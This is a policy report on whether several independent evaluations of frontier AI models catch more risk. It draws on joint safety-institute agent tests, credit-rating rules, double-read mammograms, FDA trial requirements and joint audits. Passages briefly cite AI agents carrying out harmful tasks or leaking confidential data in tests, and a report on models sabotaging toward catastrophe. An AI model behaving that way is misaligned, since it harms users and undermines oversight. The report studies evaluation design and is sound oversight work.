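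The better model's pass rate ranged from about 33% to 57% depending on the language, and the weaker model's from 14% to 35%. With 156 tasks, each figure has a margin of error of up to about 8 percentage points, so chance probably doesn't explain all of the variation. But the models' language skills may not explain the rest. People from different institutes graded different languages, and some were more likely than others to mark a case as impossible to judge. Translation errors also broke some of the tools. The exercise therefore can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of the testers.

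The results depended heavily on the grader. Seah and colleagues compared human verdicts with those of two AI judges. One disagreed with the humans on 15–36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient. For example, when an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, the humans counted it as a failure, but some AI judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished. In Mandarin Chinese, however, both AI judges were stricter than the humans, so a regulator could not correct for their leniency by adjusting every score by the same amount.

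The exercise also included hacking tests, which the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran on two other models. The teams changed one setting at a time to see which mattered. Changing the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools made no significant difference. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process hardly helped, and more randomness in the answers worsened only one model's performance. The choice of benchmark had by far the biggest effect. Two evaluators who use different benchmarks could therefore reach very different conclusions, even if they use identical technical settings.

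Chance also affected the results. On one benchmark, two models attempted each of 79 hacking tasks ten times. One model had a mix of successes and failures on 39 of the tasks, and the other had a mix on 45. If a model has an even chance of solving a task, two evaluators who each test it once will get different results half the time. Repeating the test removes most of this disagreement, and in this exercise the uncertainty stopped falling after about five attempts.

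Adan and colleagues found no later published exercise by the whole network, but two of its members ran a more revealing test. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Singaporean and Korean institutes tested the same three models on the same 12 office and customer-service scenarios. In one, the agent had to send an outside company a meeting summary without revealing that its own firm was considering suing that company. Each institute wrote six scenarios and built its own software to run all 12, with ten runs per model. They shared the pass criteria, an AI judge and an AI model that played the user.

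The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent met every safety criterion, and the percentage in which it also did the whole task correctly.

| Scenarios written by | Model | Fully safe: Singapore's tests | Fully safe: Korea's tests | Safe and correct: Singapore's tests | Safe and correct: Korea's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 52% | 57% | 17% | 15% |
| Singapore | B | 100% | 98% | 58% | 35% |
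| Singapore | C | 55% | 47% | 23% | 27% |
| Korea | A | 46% | 40% | 21% | 20% |
| Korea | B | 60% | 53% | 36% | 32% |
| Korea | C | 37% | 38% | 19% | 18% |

For a decision about safety, the two sets of tests gave much the same results. The fully safe percentages never differ by more than 8 points, and both institutes found Model B the safest on both sets of scenarios. Baek and colleagues stress how hard it was for the institutes to reproduce each other's scores. The largest gap, for Model B on Singapore's scenarios, supports them, though it is almost entirely about whether the agent did the task correctly.

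Small differences in results can still decide whether a model passes when its score is near the threshold. On the scenarios that Singapore wrote, Model C would have passed Singapore's tests and failed Korea's if the rule had required at least half of the runs to be fully safe. With about 60 runs each, chance could easily produce that difference.

The institutes' results may also have agreed partly because they used the same judge and criteria. If the criteria omitted a kind of leak, neither institute would have counted it. But precise criteria seem to have made the grading much more reliable. The institutes asked factual questions, such as whether an email contained an API key (a kind of password for software). When people checked a sample, they agreed with the AI judge on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. These figures are far better than those from the 2025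 exercise, although the tasks and judges were different.

In one of the remaining disagreements, an agent was supposed to summarise reports of software problems and remove any secrets, but it read only the titles and so never saw the secrets. The AI judge counted this as safe, while the human reviewer decided that the agent's handling of secrets had not been tested. Counting such cases as passes would make an incompetent agent look safe, and they were more common in Korea's runs. When Korea ran Singapore's scenarios, 12.8% of the safety criteria for Model A didn't apply because the agent never reached the risky step, compared with 2.1% when Singapore ran them.

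### Checks on models that companies released

None of these exercises decided whether a company could release a model. The closest examples from real releases are checks of a developer's conclusion, and most of them agreed with the developer. For instance, METR's 2026 assessments of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5.1 both supported the developer's view, though the GPT-5.6 Sol assessment relied partly on OpenAI's figures.

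In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Anthropic published two reviews alongside the report, one by its own staff and one by METR. Having two reviews provided redundancy, but both started from Anthropic's written argument, which may have directed the reviewers' attention to the same evidence.

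No two outside evaluators in these cases published opposite verdicts on the same risk in the same model. Evaluators may rarely disagree that sharply, but disagreements may also be less likely to become public. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses private information. They add that public documents rarely show whether somebody softened or withheld a negative finding. Evaluators told NPR that there are no standards for what their reports must include.

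Even moderately selective publication could make evaluators look more consistent than they are. Suppose two evaluators agree on 80% of models, and all of their agreements become public but only half of their disagreements do. The published record would then show agreement in 89% of cases. Even a complete record would not show how often both evaluators were wrong about the same model, because nobody knows the true risk of most released models.

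## How do credit-rating rules combine several ratings, and did it work?

AI evaluators have rarely worked under a rule that combines several verdicts into one decision. Credit-rating agencies have worked under such rules for about two decades, and researchers can compare their ratings with bond prices and with what borrowers later repaid.

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The grades run from AAA, the safest, through AA, A and BBB to BB, B and below. Smaller steps between them, such as BBB+ and BBB−, are called notches. Bonds rated BBB− or above are "investment grade", and anything lower is "high yield", or junk. The borrower that issues the bond normally pays for the rating.

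Regulation made the agencies gatekeepers by tying investors' obligations to these grades. US life insurers, for example, had to hold over three times as much capital in reserve against a BB bond as against a BBB one (Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann 2009, *Tiebreaker*). Many pension funds' own charters also restrict them from buying junk bonds. Institutions with such limits held more than half of all corporate bonds, so an issuer rated just below investment grade lost many potential buyers and had to pay more to borrow.

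### The rules

Under the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, an international standard for banks, a bank with one rating for a loan or bond uses that rating. If it has two that imply different amounts of capital, it uses the one that requires more. If it has three or more, it takes the two that require the least capital and uses whichever of those requires more. The version in effect in 2019 had the same rule in slightly different words.

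The EU's rules for insurers, known as Solvency II, work the same way. Article 4 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2014) requires an insurer with more than two ratings available to take the two with the lowest capital requirements and apply the higher of these. For example, an insurer should treat a bank rated AAA, AA and A as AA, the worse of the two most favourable ratings. This example comes from a 2018 question to EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority. EIOPA's answer covered only the simpler case of two ratings, but the regulation's wording clearly gives this result.

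American insurance regulators have changed their rule for combining ratings several times. According to Bongaerts and colleagues, a rule introduced in 2001 gave a standard bond favourable treatment automatically if one agency rated it A− or higher, or if two rated it BBB− or higher. In 2004, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' organisation, adopted a simpler rule under which one rating was enough. If a bond had more than one, NAIC guidance was to use the "second highest". In 2007, the regulators switched to the second lowest.

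With two ratings, the second-highest and second-lowest rules both use the lower one, and with three, both use the middle one. They differ once there are four, as the table shows. The lowest-rating rule was proposed for US banks in July 2008 to stop issuers from exploiting differences between agencies. The table includes the best-rating rule for comparison.

| Rule | AAA, AA | AAA, AA, A | AAA, AA, A, BBB |
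|---|---|---|---|
| Second-best (Basel, Solvency II, US insurers from 2004) | AA | AA | AA |
| Second-worst (US insurers from 2007) | AA | AA | A |
| Lowest (2008 proposal for US banks) | AA | A | BBB |
| Best | AAA | AAA | AAA |

These rules also affect how many ratings an issuer wants. Under the second-best rule, a second rating can only hurt the issuer, and any further rating can only help. Under the second-worst rule, a third rating can also only help, but a fourth can only hurt. Under the lowest-rating rule, no extra rating can help, so an issuer has no regulatory reason to get more than the minimum. The best-rating rule has the opposite problem, since an extra rating can improve the result but never worsen it.

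The rules limit how investors choose among ratings. The Basel Committee forbids banks to "cherry-pick" ratings, and an EU insurer must name the agencies it relies on and use their ratings consistently, including ratings that the issuer did not ask for. These limits apply to the bank or insurer that holds the bond, but the issuer still decides which agencies to hire.

Solvency II has one check that the issuer can't influence in this way. For its larger or more complex investments, an insurer must make its own assessment, which counts only if it is at least as strict as the agencies' result. This assessment can therefore only raise the capital requirement, whereas a third agency's rating can only lower it.

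### The EU's two-rating requirement

None of these rules obliges an issuer to get a second rating, but Article 8c of the EU's regulation on rating agencies does for structured products, which repackage loans or other debts into new securities. An issuer who wants a rating for such a product must appoint at least two agencies, to work "independently of each other". The agencies must not belong to the same group, own shares in each other or have board members in common. The requirement was still in the online rulebook of ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, in June 2026.

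A law requiring two evaluations of each AI model would look much like this article. It prevents one company from supplying both opinions under different names. But the issuer chooses and pays both agencies, and the article doesn't require them to use different methods or data, so they could easily make the same mistake. The article also sets only a minimum, so an issuer with one good and one bad rating may hire a third agency. If the third rating is good, the bad one would no longer count under Solvency II.

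### What third ratings did for American companies

Bongaerts and colleagues studied how issuers used this option in the US corporate bond market from 2000 to 2008. Moody's and S&P rated almost all large bonds, and Fitch typically supplied the third rating. If Moody's and S&P disagreed about whether a bond was investment grade, the lower rating counted, so the bond was classed as junk. If Fitch also rated the bond, the middle of the three ratings counted. Fitch could therefore lift the bond into investment grade, but a Fitch rating below investment grade would leave it classed as junk.

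A bond's regulatory class improved in about 25% of cases where Fitch added a rating. Most of these improvements did not move the bond from junk to investment grade, but issuers seemed to care most about the ones that did. A bond was about twice as likely to get a Fitch rating in a given period if Moody's and S&P disagreed about whether it was investment grade.

A bond's credit spread is the extra interest that investors demand compared with a government bond. When Fitch broke a tie, a bond that it placed in investment grade ended up with a spread about 40 basis points (0.4 percentage points) lower than one that it left as junk. This is a large effect, since the average spread in the sample was about 173 basis points. A company borrowing $500 million would save about $2 million a year. Spreads fell after a favourable Fitch rating but did not change after an unfavourable one.

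Elsewhere on the rating scale, investors largely ignored Fitch. Adding a Fitch rating did not significantly lower a bond's spread, whether it matched the other two ratings or was more favourable. In an analysis of all three agencies' rating changes together, a downgrade by Moody's was associated with a rise of 8 basis points in the spread and one by S&P with a rise of 17, but Fitch's changes had no significant effect.

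Investors had good reason to give Fitch less weight. The researchers scored each agency on how well its ratings predicted which bonds would default within a year, on a scale where random ratings score 0% and perfect ones 100%. Moody's scored 77.9%, S&P 76.5% and Fitch 71.8%. Fitch's ratings were still informative, but they added almost nothing to predictions based on Moody's or S&P's, while a rating from either of those agencies significantly improved predictions based on Fitch's. This pattern is consistent with correlated evaluators, one of which is somewhat less accurate than the others.

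### Information, shopping or certification?

Bongaerts and colleagues consider three reasons why an issuer might pay for another rating. Under the information hypothesis, an extra opinion reduces investors' uncertainty. Under the rating-shopping hypothesis, the issuer looks for a more generous agency, hoping investors will believe it. Under the regulatory-certification hypothesis, the issuer needs the extra rating to meet a rule, whether or not investors learn anything from it. The table simplifies the predictions the researchers compared.

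| Prediction | Information | Shopping | Certification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extra rating that agrees with the others lowers the spread | Yes | No | No | No |
| A more favourable extra rating lowers the spread | Yes | Yes | Only at the investment-grade line | Only at the line |
| Issuers seek more ratings when a bond's risk is uncertain | Yes | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Issuers seek an extra rating when it could secure investment grade | Possibly | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
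| The extra rating is especially generous near the line | No | Yes | Not necessarily | Some signs |
| Bonds with an extra rating change grade more often | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The second row is the main reason for preferring the certification explanation to the shopping one. Spreads fell only where the Fitch rating changed a bond's legal treatment. If issuers could fool investors by adding a Fitch rating, spreads should have fallen across the whole scale, because Fitch was more generous than Moody's and S&P throughout. The last row is consistent with issuers buying a third rating as insurance against a later downgrade to junk by Moody's or S&P.

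A study by Kisgen and Strahan also supports this explanation. As Bongaerts and colleagues describe it, bond spreads moved towards the ratings of a smaller agency, Dominion, after US authorities recognised it for regulatory purposes. The effect was much stronger around the investment-grade line. Official recognition should have mattered less if investors had valued only Dominion's analysis.

But the evidence doesn't rule out shopping for ratings at the investment-grade boundary. When Moody's and S&P disagreed about a bond, adding a Fitch rating improved its regulatory class about 65% of the time, and about 85% of the time when investment grade was at stake. Issuers may have gone to Fitch when they expected a favourable rating, or Fitch may have been more generous when its rating mattered most. The researchers couldn't observe shopping directly because they had no record of ratings that issuers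 requested privately and then dropped. Ties were also rare, making up about 3% of the quarterly observations in the price data.

Certification is hardly more reassuring to a regulator than shopping, because in either case issuers bought the third opinion most often when it could change the decision in their favour, and it gave investors little information about the risk. A lenient third evaluator can undo much of the protection that the first two provide. Suppose the developer in the running example can add a third evaluator who always approves, and two passes out of three are enough. The system then needs only one pass from the original two evaluators, so the false-pass rate rises from 4% to 36%, while the false-alarm rate falls from 19% to 1%.

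Fitch was much less lenient than that. Judging from the researchers' figures, when Fitch broke a tie at the investment-grade line, the bond ended up investment grade about 70% of the time. The researchers also tested whether Fitch's tie-breaking ratings predicted defaults and found no significant effect in either direction. The study therefore shows that issuers used the second-best rule to their advantage, but it doesn't show that this let many bad bonds through. Presumably, the stricter worse-of-two rule would have wrongly classed some of the bonds that Fitch lifted to investment grade as too risky.

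### Why issuers shop, and why competition can make it worse

Shopping can make ratings too favourable even if every agency is honest. Suppose agencies' errors average zero, and an issuer privately asks three of them for a rating but publishes only the best. The published rating will be too favourable by 0.85 standard deviations on average, just as the lowest of three scores is too low by the same amount. This bias is about 0.4 notches if the standard deviation is half a notch, as it might be for a simple bond, but 1.7 notches for a complicated security with a standard deviation of two notches.

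This helps explain the main result of the theoretical model in Skreta and Veldkamp's *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), which is that issuers have more incentive to shop for ratings when their products are more complex. Agencies are more likely to disagree about a complex product, so asking another agency is more likely to produce a higher rating.

Requiring two published ratings helps less if issuers can keep others private. An issuer who consults five agencies and publishes the two best ratings satisfies a worse-of-two rule, but the rating that counts is the second best of five. With the error rates from the running example, the false-pass rate would be 26.3% instead of 4%. The Basel Committee recognises part of this problem. It treats an agency's preliminary indication of a rating, given before the issuer hires it, as a conflict of interest that the agency must disclose.

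In Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's model in *The Credit Ratings Game* (2009), agencies have a reason to inflate ratings if some investors take them at face value. Bongaerts and colleagues report that having two agencies rather than one gives issuers more incentive to shop around for ratings, which makes the inflation worse. An agency that refuses to give a good rating may lose the fee to its competitor.

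Concern for its reputation might keep an agency honest, but competition can weaken that too. Imagine that an agency can earn $1 million by inflating a rating, with a 10% chance that the public finds out and the agency loses all its future profits. If those profits are worth $15 million, the expected loss is $1.5 million and honesty pays. If competition cuts them to $8 million, the expected loss is only $800,000 and inflating the rating pays. (These figures are invented.)

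In *Reputation and Competition*, Becker and Milbourn studied the growth of Fitch's market share after 1989. They found evidence that ratings from Moody's and S&P became more favourable to issuers and less informative when competition from Fitch was stronger. They suggest that the agencies had less future profit to protect, and so less reason to invest in good analysis, and that competition may have made them more responsive to what issuers wanted. A new evaluator can therefore change how the existing ones behave, which calculations with fixed error rates leave out.

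Other research is more favourable to the agencies. Covitz and Harrison concluded that concern for reputation outweighed the temptation to please paying customers. Jewell and Livingston looked for rating shopping and found none. They also found that Fitch's ratings no longer appeared higher when they compared only bonds that all three agencies had rated, although Bongaerts and colleagues found that the difference persisted in their later data. Cantor and Packer found that third agencies gave higher ratings in 1994, but found no evidence that issuers hired them for information, shopping or certification. Their study lacked bond prices, so it was less able to detect these effects. Bannier and Tyrell make a theoretical case for competition, describing conditions in which it encourages investors to do more research of their own and makes the market more efficient.

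The evidence as a whole suggests that corporate ratings had value, although the rated companies paid for them. Even Fitch's ratings predicted defaults far better than chance. Problems were more likely where a small difference in the rating had a large effect on the issuer, and probably also where the product was hard to assess.

### Mortgage securities before 2008

Mortgage-backed securities were hard to assess and heavily dependent on ratings. They pay investors from a pool of home loans, and issuers often divided the payments into slices, with the safest slices paid first. A rating therefore depended on a forecast of how many borrowers would default and how many would default at once.

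American insurers already had to use the lower of two ratings or the middle of three. These rules could stop an issuer from relying on one unusually generous rating when stricter ones were public. They did not prevent the crisis, in which many highly rated mortgage securities lost much of their value. If every agency underestimated the chance of house prices falling across the whole country, taking the lower of two ratings would have helped little. The rules also counted only existing ratings, so a strict agency that the issuer had not hired had no effect. The agencies' shared mistakes and issuers' shopping for lenient agencies could both have caused the failure, and we can't tell from the crisis alone how much each contributed.

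Using the same ratings everywhere also made the consequences worse. ESMA's *Technical Advice On reducing sole and mechanistic reliance on external credit ratings* (2015) quotes a warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body, that people had taken the ratings in regulations for an official "seal of approval". Investors then had less reason to do their own analysis, and a downgrade could make many of them sell at once. Requiring several ratings would not have solved this if investors still relied on the combined result without checking it.

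After the crisis, regulators disagreed about whether they needed more ratings or fewer. The EU required two for structured products. The US Congress told federal agencies to remove ratings from their regulations. State insurance regulators replaced ratings of mortgage securities with financial models, which a contractor runs under their supervision. *Proposed Amendment to the Purposes and Procedures Manual* (Therriault, Perlman and Lee, 2026) dates this change to 2009 for home mortgages and 2010 for commercial ones. The change replaced several evaluators chosen by the issuer with one chosen by the regulators, which ended rating shopping for these securities. But a mistake in the model could now affect every insurer that held them.

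The regulators have kept using the agencies' ratings for collateralised loan obligations, which are complex products built from pools of mostly risky corporate loans. In 2023, they decided to switch to their own model, but they kept postponing the change. In 2026, their committees backed a proposal from the American Academy of Actuaries to keep using the ratings, with an extra capital charge for some of the riskier slices.

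### American insurers' ratings today

American regulators still have trouble with ratings of other securities. In 2021, their staff found large differences between the ratings that agencies gave the same security. At a meeting, the staff suggested requiring at least two ratings and using the lowest, according to the law firm Mayer Brown, but the regulators took no action at that meeting.

Insurance regulators later chose to review suspicious ratings individually. *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026) explains that if the regulators' own analysts disagree with a rating by at least three notches, they can ask a group of regulators to exclude it. This resembles a veto by an evaluator whom the issuer did not choose, but if another agency has rated the security, the insurer can use that rating instead. Under a 2024 draft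 of the process, the insurer could also obtain a new rating for the purpose. The minutes of the NAIC's *Valuation of Securities (E) Task Force* (2023) record a staff member telling regulators that insurers could go to another agency "to get a different answer". A rejected rating should probably trigger a stricter review of any replacement.

The regulators also want to check the agencies themselves. NAIC's *Credit Rating Provider (E) Working Group* (2026) acknowledges "blind reliance" on the agencies' own account of how their grades correspond to the regulators' categories. More than 152,000 securities depended on agency ratings in 2024. Under the proposal, regulators would test whether equivalent grades from different agencies were followed by similar default rates, and whether agencies agreed when they rated the same securities. InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurers, rating firms push back on NAIC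 credit rating oversight plan* reports that insurers and rating firms have objected to parts of the plan.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

AI developers would have similar incentives to bond issuers if they chose and paid their evaluators and needed a fixed number of passes. A developer with one pass and one fail would have good reason to seek a lenient third evaluator, especially if another fail wouldn't hurt its chances. Evaluators are also likely to disagree about advanced AI at least as much as rating agencies disagree about complex securities, which would make shopping around more worthwhile. A regulator could reduce the problem by fixing the number of evaluators in advance and counting every verdict, including those the developer obtained privately. It would be safer still for the regulator to choose the evaluators.

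Other features of the bond market have no close equivalent in AI. Investors lose their own money if they trust a bad rating, which may be why they paid little attention to Fitch when its rating had no legal effect. People harmed by a dangerous AI system may never have bought it or seen its evaluation, so market pressure is less likely to expose a lenient evaluator. Insurers can survive a few bad ratings because they spread their money over many bonds and hold capital against losses, whereas a single false pass for an AI system could be much more serious.

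The most important difference is that bond defaults are visible and fairly common. The Basel Committee once proposed that supervisors look more closely at an agency if more than 2.4% of its BBB-rated borrowers defaulted within three years. An agency with 1,000 such borrowers would have about 24 defaults at that rate. Twice as many would be easy to notice, although the cause could be a recession rather than lax ratings.

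An AI evaluator's record would be much less informative. Suppose a careful evaluator clears 20 models a year, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster, while a careless one clears 20 with a 2% chance each. After three years, the careful evaluator would have a 55% chance of a record with no disasters, and the careless one would still have a 30% chance.

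## Do second checks work in medicine and auditing?

Breast screening, drug approval and company auditing have all had rules requiring a second check. The evidence is best for breast screening, because a cancer that the readers miss is often found later, so researchers can tell which readings were correct.

### Two readers for each mammogram

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and recall the woman for more tests if it looks suspicious. Clearing a woman who has cancer is a false pass, and recalling a healthy woman is a false alarm. Some programmes recall a woman if either reader finds the mammogram suspicious, which is the weakest-result rule. In others, the readers discuss their disagreements or a third radiologist settles them, which is called arbitration.

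*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* measured what a second radiologist added in 99,013 screenings, without knowing the first one's verdict. The study's totals count every recall by either reader, as the weakest-result rule would. The second reader added 612 recalls, and 82 of these women had cancer. That is 13% more cancers than the first reader found alone, with about 6.5 false alarms for each extra cancer, compared with fewer than four per cancer among the first reader's recalls. The second reading still seems worthwhile, since a false alarm means anxiety and sometimes a biopsy, while a missed cancer can be fatal.

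*Inter-observer variability in mammography screening and effect of type and number* calculated what would happen if pairs drawn from eight radiologists discussed their disagreements. The pairs would find 37 more cancers and refer 148 more women, which is about three false alarms for each extra cancer. They would also dismiss one cancer that the first reader had spotted.

| Rule for two readers | Outcome per 1,000 screenings | One reader | Two readers |
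|---|---|---|---|
| Either can recall | Women recalled | 29.6 | 35.8 |
| Either can recall | Cancers found | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Discussion settles disagreements | Women recalled | 12.4 | 13.6 |
| Discussion settles disagreements | Cancers found | 4.6 | 5.0 |

The radiologists in the first study recalled women more than twice as often to begin with, so the table can't show exactly how much discussion changes the result. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) gives more direct evidence from one British screening unit. It followed 815 women whose readers had disagreed. The unit recalled 312 of them after a consensus meeting and found 40 cancers. Recalling all 815 would have added 503 women.

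Some of those 503 may have had cancer. If a third radiologist judged every disputed case independently, arbitration would amount to a majority vote. In the running example, a majority vote would cut the false-alarm rate from 19% to 2.8% but raise the false-pass rate from 4% to 10.4%. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* cites two studies of women whose suspicious mammograms had been dismissed at a consensus meeting. These women developed cancer before their next screening more often than women whom both readers had cleared. An AI regulator who overrules one evaluator's fail should therefore monitor that system more closely than a system that passed every evaluation.

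### What both readers miss

In the study of eight radiologists, a single reader found 63.9% of the cancers on average, and a pair found 68.6%. If the two readers' misses had been independent, a pair would have found 87%. The figures imply a correlation of about 0.8 between the misses, assuming the discussions dismissed few cancers. That is higher than nearly all the correlations researchers have measured between AI graders.

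Much of this overlap probably comes from the X-ray itself. Specialists went back to the earlier mammograms of women whose cancers had appeared between screenings (interval cancers). Even knowing that the women had developed cancer, they could see only 20–25% of these cancers. The others were invisible or had not yet grown, so a third or fourth radiologist looking at the same picture would hardly have helped. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, despite using two readers.

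The choice of second reader also matters. Two of the eight radiologists specialised in breast imaging, and as second readers they found 25 of the 37 extra cancers. Choosing the right second evaluator may therefore help more than adding a third.

### When AI is one of the readers

An AI system might notice different things from a radiologist. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the software gave its highest score to about 45% of mammograms from women who later developed interval cancers. It would not necessarily have caught that many, because about a tenth of all mammograms scored that high in a Swedish trial that used an earlier version, and most of those were from healthy women.

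*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviews trials of AI systems that read mammograms. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, a radiologist and an AI system together found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a margin of error from no difference to 9%. The AI system alone found about 2% fewer than the two radiologists, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

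The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software sent low-risk and medium-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 under ordinary double reading. They also did 44% less reading in the AI group, and false alarms did not rise significantly.

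Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have harmed the woman. But *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that most of the extra cancers in MASAI were small and invasive. Interval cancers were 12% rarer in the AI group, although the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that a programme can improve detection while using fewer second readings.

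Besides replacing one reader, MASAI concentrated second readings on the riskiest cases. An AI regulator could do the same by requiring a second evaluation only for the most capable models or those with a borderline first result. But a blind spot in the first evaluation could make a model look harmless, and it would then never get a second.

Older software was less useful. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* describes a 2006–2007 trial in which one reader with a computer aid found almost exactly as many cancers as two readers, but recalled 3.9% of women instead of 3.4%. More recently, detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings and false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63% after the country introduced AI-assisted reading, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Other changes over the same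 period may explain part of that improvement.

Arbitration can discard some of the correct findings that a different kind of reader adds. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* replaced the second reader with AI for 50,000 past screenings in the British health service, and 22 human readers settled the disagreements. This arrangement was about as accurate as using two human readers. The arbitrators rightly overruled many of the AI system's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women who turned out to have cancer, presumably because they couldn't see what the software had detected. An evaluator of AI systems that uses an unusual method could also struggle to persuade a panel, so it should have to show its evidence and the panel should have to respond to that evidence.

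### Two trials for each drug

In 1962, the US Congress required drug makers to prove through "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that their products work. The FDA's *Providing Clinical Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (1998) explains that the agency took the plural to mean at least two trials, each convincing by itself. If a company ran only two trials, both had to succeed, so the weaker result determined whether the company met the requirement.

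At the usual threshold for statistical significance, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of succeeding in one trial, but only a one in 1,600 chance (0.025²) of succeeding in two independent trials. Requiring two successes also makes it harder for an effective drug to pass. If it has a 90% chance of succeeding in each trial, it succeeds in both 81% of the time, so the chance of wrongly rejecting it rises from 10% to 19%.

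A company could get the same protection against chance from one larger trial with a stricter threshold. To give a useless drug a one-in-1,600 chance of passing and an effective drug an 81% chance, that trial would need about 1.6 times as many patients as one ordinary trial, which is a fifth fewer than two ordinary trials need. If chance were the only worry, one large trial would be the better choice.

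The FDA's 1998 guidance gives other reasons for wanting a second trial. A trial can have a bias that nobody notices. Its result may depend on how one hospital diagnoses or treats its patients, and occasionally an investigator commits fraud. A bigger trial run by the same people in the same way would not solve these problems, but a separate trial might.

Even a separate trial won't help with a flaw that both trials share. Many trials measure a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size or a blood test result, in place of what patients care about. Suppose a drug improves the blood test result but doesn't help anybody live longer or feel better. If each trial has a 90% chance of detecting the improvement, both will succeed 81% of the time, and the one-in-1,600 figure is irrelevant. Two trials can also share an outdated comparison treatment, which makes the new drug look better than it would against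 current care.

The 1998 guidance warned that repeating a trial exactly leaves the conclusion open to any bias in the trial's design. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft meant to replace it, suggests that two different trials may be more persuasive than two identical ones. For example, one trial could test whether a drug relieves symptoms, and the other whether it helps sicker patients survive. The risk of repeating a bias is also a reason to prefer a second AI evaluator that uses a different method.

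### The FDA's move to one trial

The two-trial standard had been weakening for years. A 1997 law confirmed that the FDA could accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as results for a related disease. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined approvals from 2016 to 2024 and found that, from 2017 onwards, the FDA most often approved new drugs on the basis of one study.

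*One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, February 2026) announced that one trial with confirmatory evidence would be the default for FDA approval. Makary was then the agency's commissioner, and Prasad ran its centre for biological products. Both had left by the end of May, according to BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship*, but the agency still published its draft guidance in June. The draft describes two ways to win approval with a single trial. The company can add strong confirmatory evidence, usually from related trials, or run an especially persuasive trial and support it with early-phase results.

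The draft is not binding, and it was apparently still not final in early December, when the agency was getting another acting commissioner (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). The FDA no longer expects two trials by default, but it can still ask for a second, for instance if the first did not represent the patients who would use the drug.

Prasad and Makary estimate that a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million and can take years. They also argue that biologists now understand many drugs well enough to expect, before the final trial, that they will work. A second trial helps less when drugs are already likely to work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs in one trial each, and only a tenth of the drugs work. About 90 of the 100 effective drugs and 22 of the 900 useless ones succeed, so a fifth of the successes are false. If half of the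 drugs work, fewer than 3% of the successes are false. A second trial reduces the share to below 1% in both cases.

Their argument is therefore good for a drug with a well-understood mechanism but weak for one whose mechanism is speculative. They accept this, and would still consider requiring two trials for a drug with a vague mechanism. The argument is less useful for frontier AI, because nobody understands these models well enough to be that confident before testing them.

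Prasad and Makary also point out that several bad trials can be as misleading as one, and they promise to examine the single trial more closely. This is a fair criticism of counting trials without looking at their quality. But their policy calls for a second trial when the first has a known limitation, whereas a second trial is most valuable when the first has a flaw nobody has noticed. A careful review of the first trial can't fully replace a second one as protection against such flaws.

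AJMC expects the FDA's shift to single pivotal trials to matter mostly for common diseases, because cancer and rare-disease drugs often needed only one trial already. An interviewee in BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* said that for conditions such as diabetes, even one large trial may not reveal all of a drug's benefits and risks. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter, wants consistent standards for all products and distrusts the agency's discretion. *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that former FDA officials were also uneasy about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

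Neither side can cite a measured effect like the 82 extra cancers found in breast screening. The one-in-1,600 figure is a calculated probability, and the number of ineffective drugs that second trials have kept off the market is much harder to establish.

### Two auditors for each company

In a joint audit, two separate accounting firms examine a company's accounts and sign one opinion. They normally divide the work and review each other's part, so only part of the work is done twice. Either firm can in principle refuse to sign.

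France and Denmark both introduced joint audits in the 1930s to make auditors more competent and independent, according to *Institutionally Sustaining or Abandoning Mandatory Joint Audits*. France still requires two auditors for many companies. In 2001, after a large financial scandal at a listed company, Denmark passed a law to end its requirement, and joint audits became voluntary in 2005, as Holm and Thinggaard (2018) note in *From joint to single audits*. That year, 68% of Danish listed companies chose a single auditor, and 98% did by 2019, according to H2A's *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark*.

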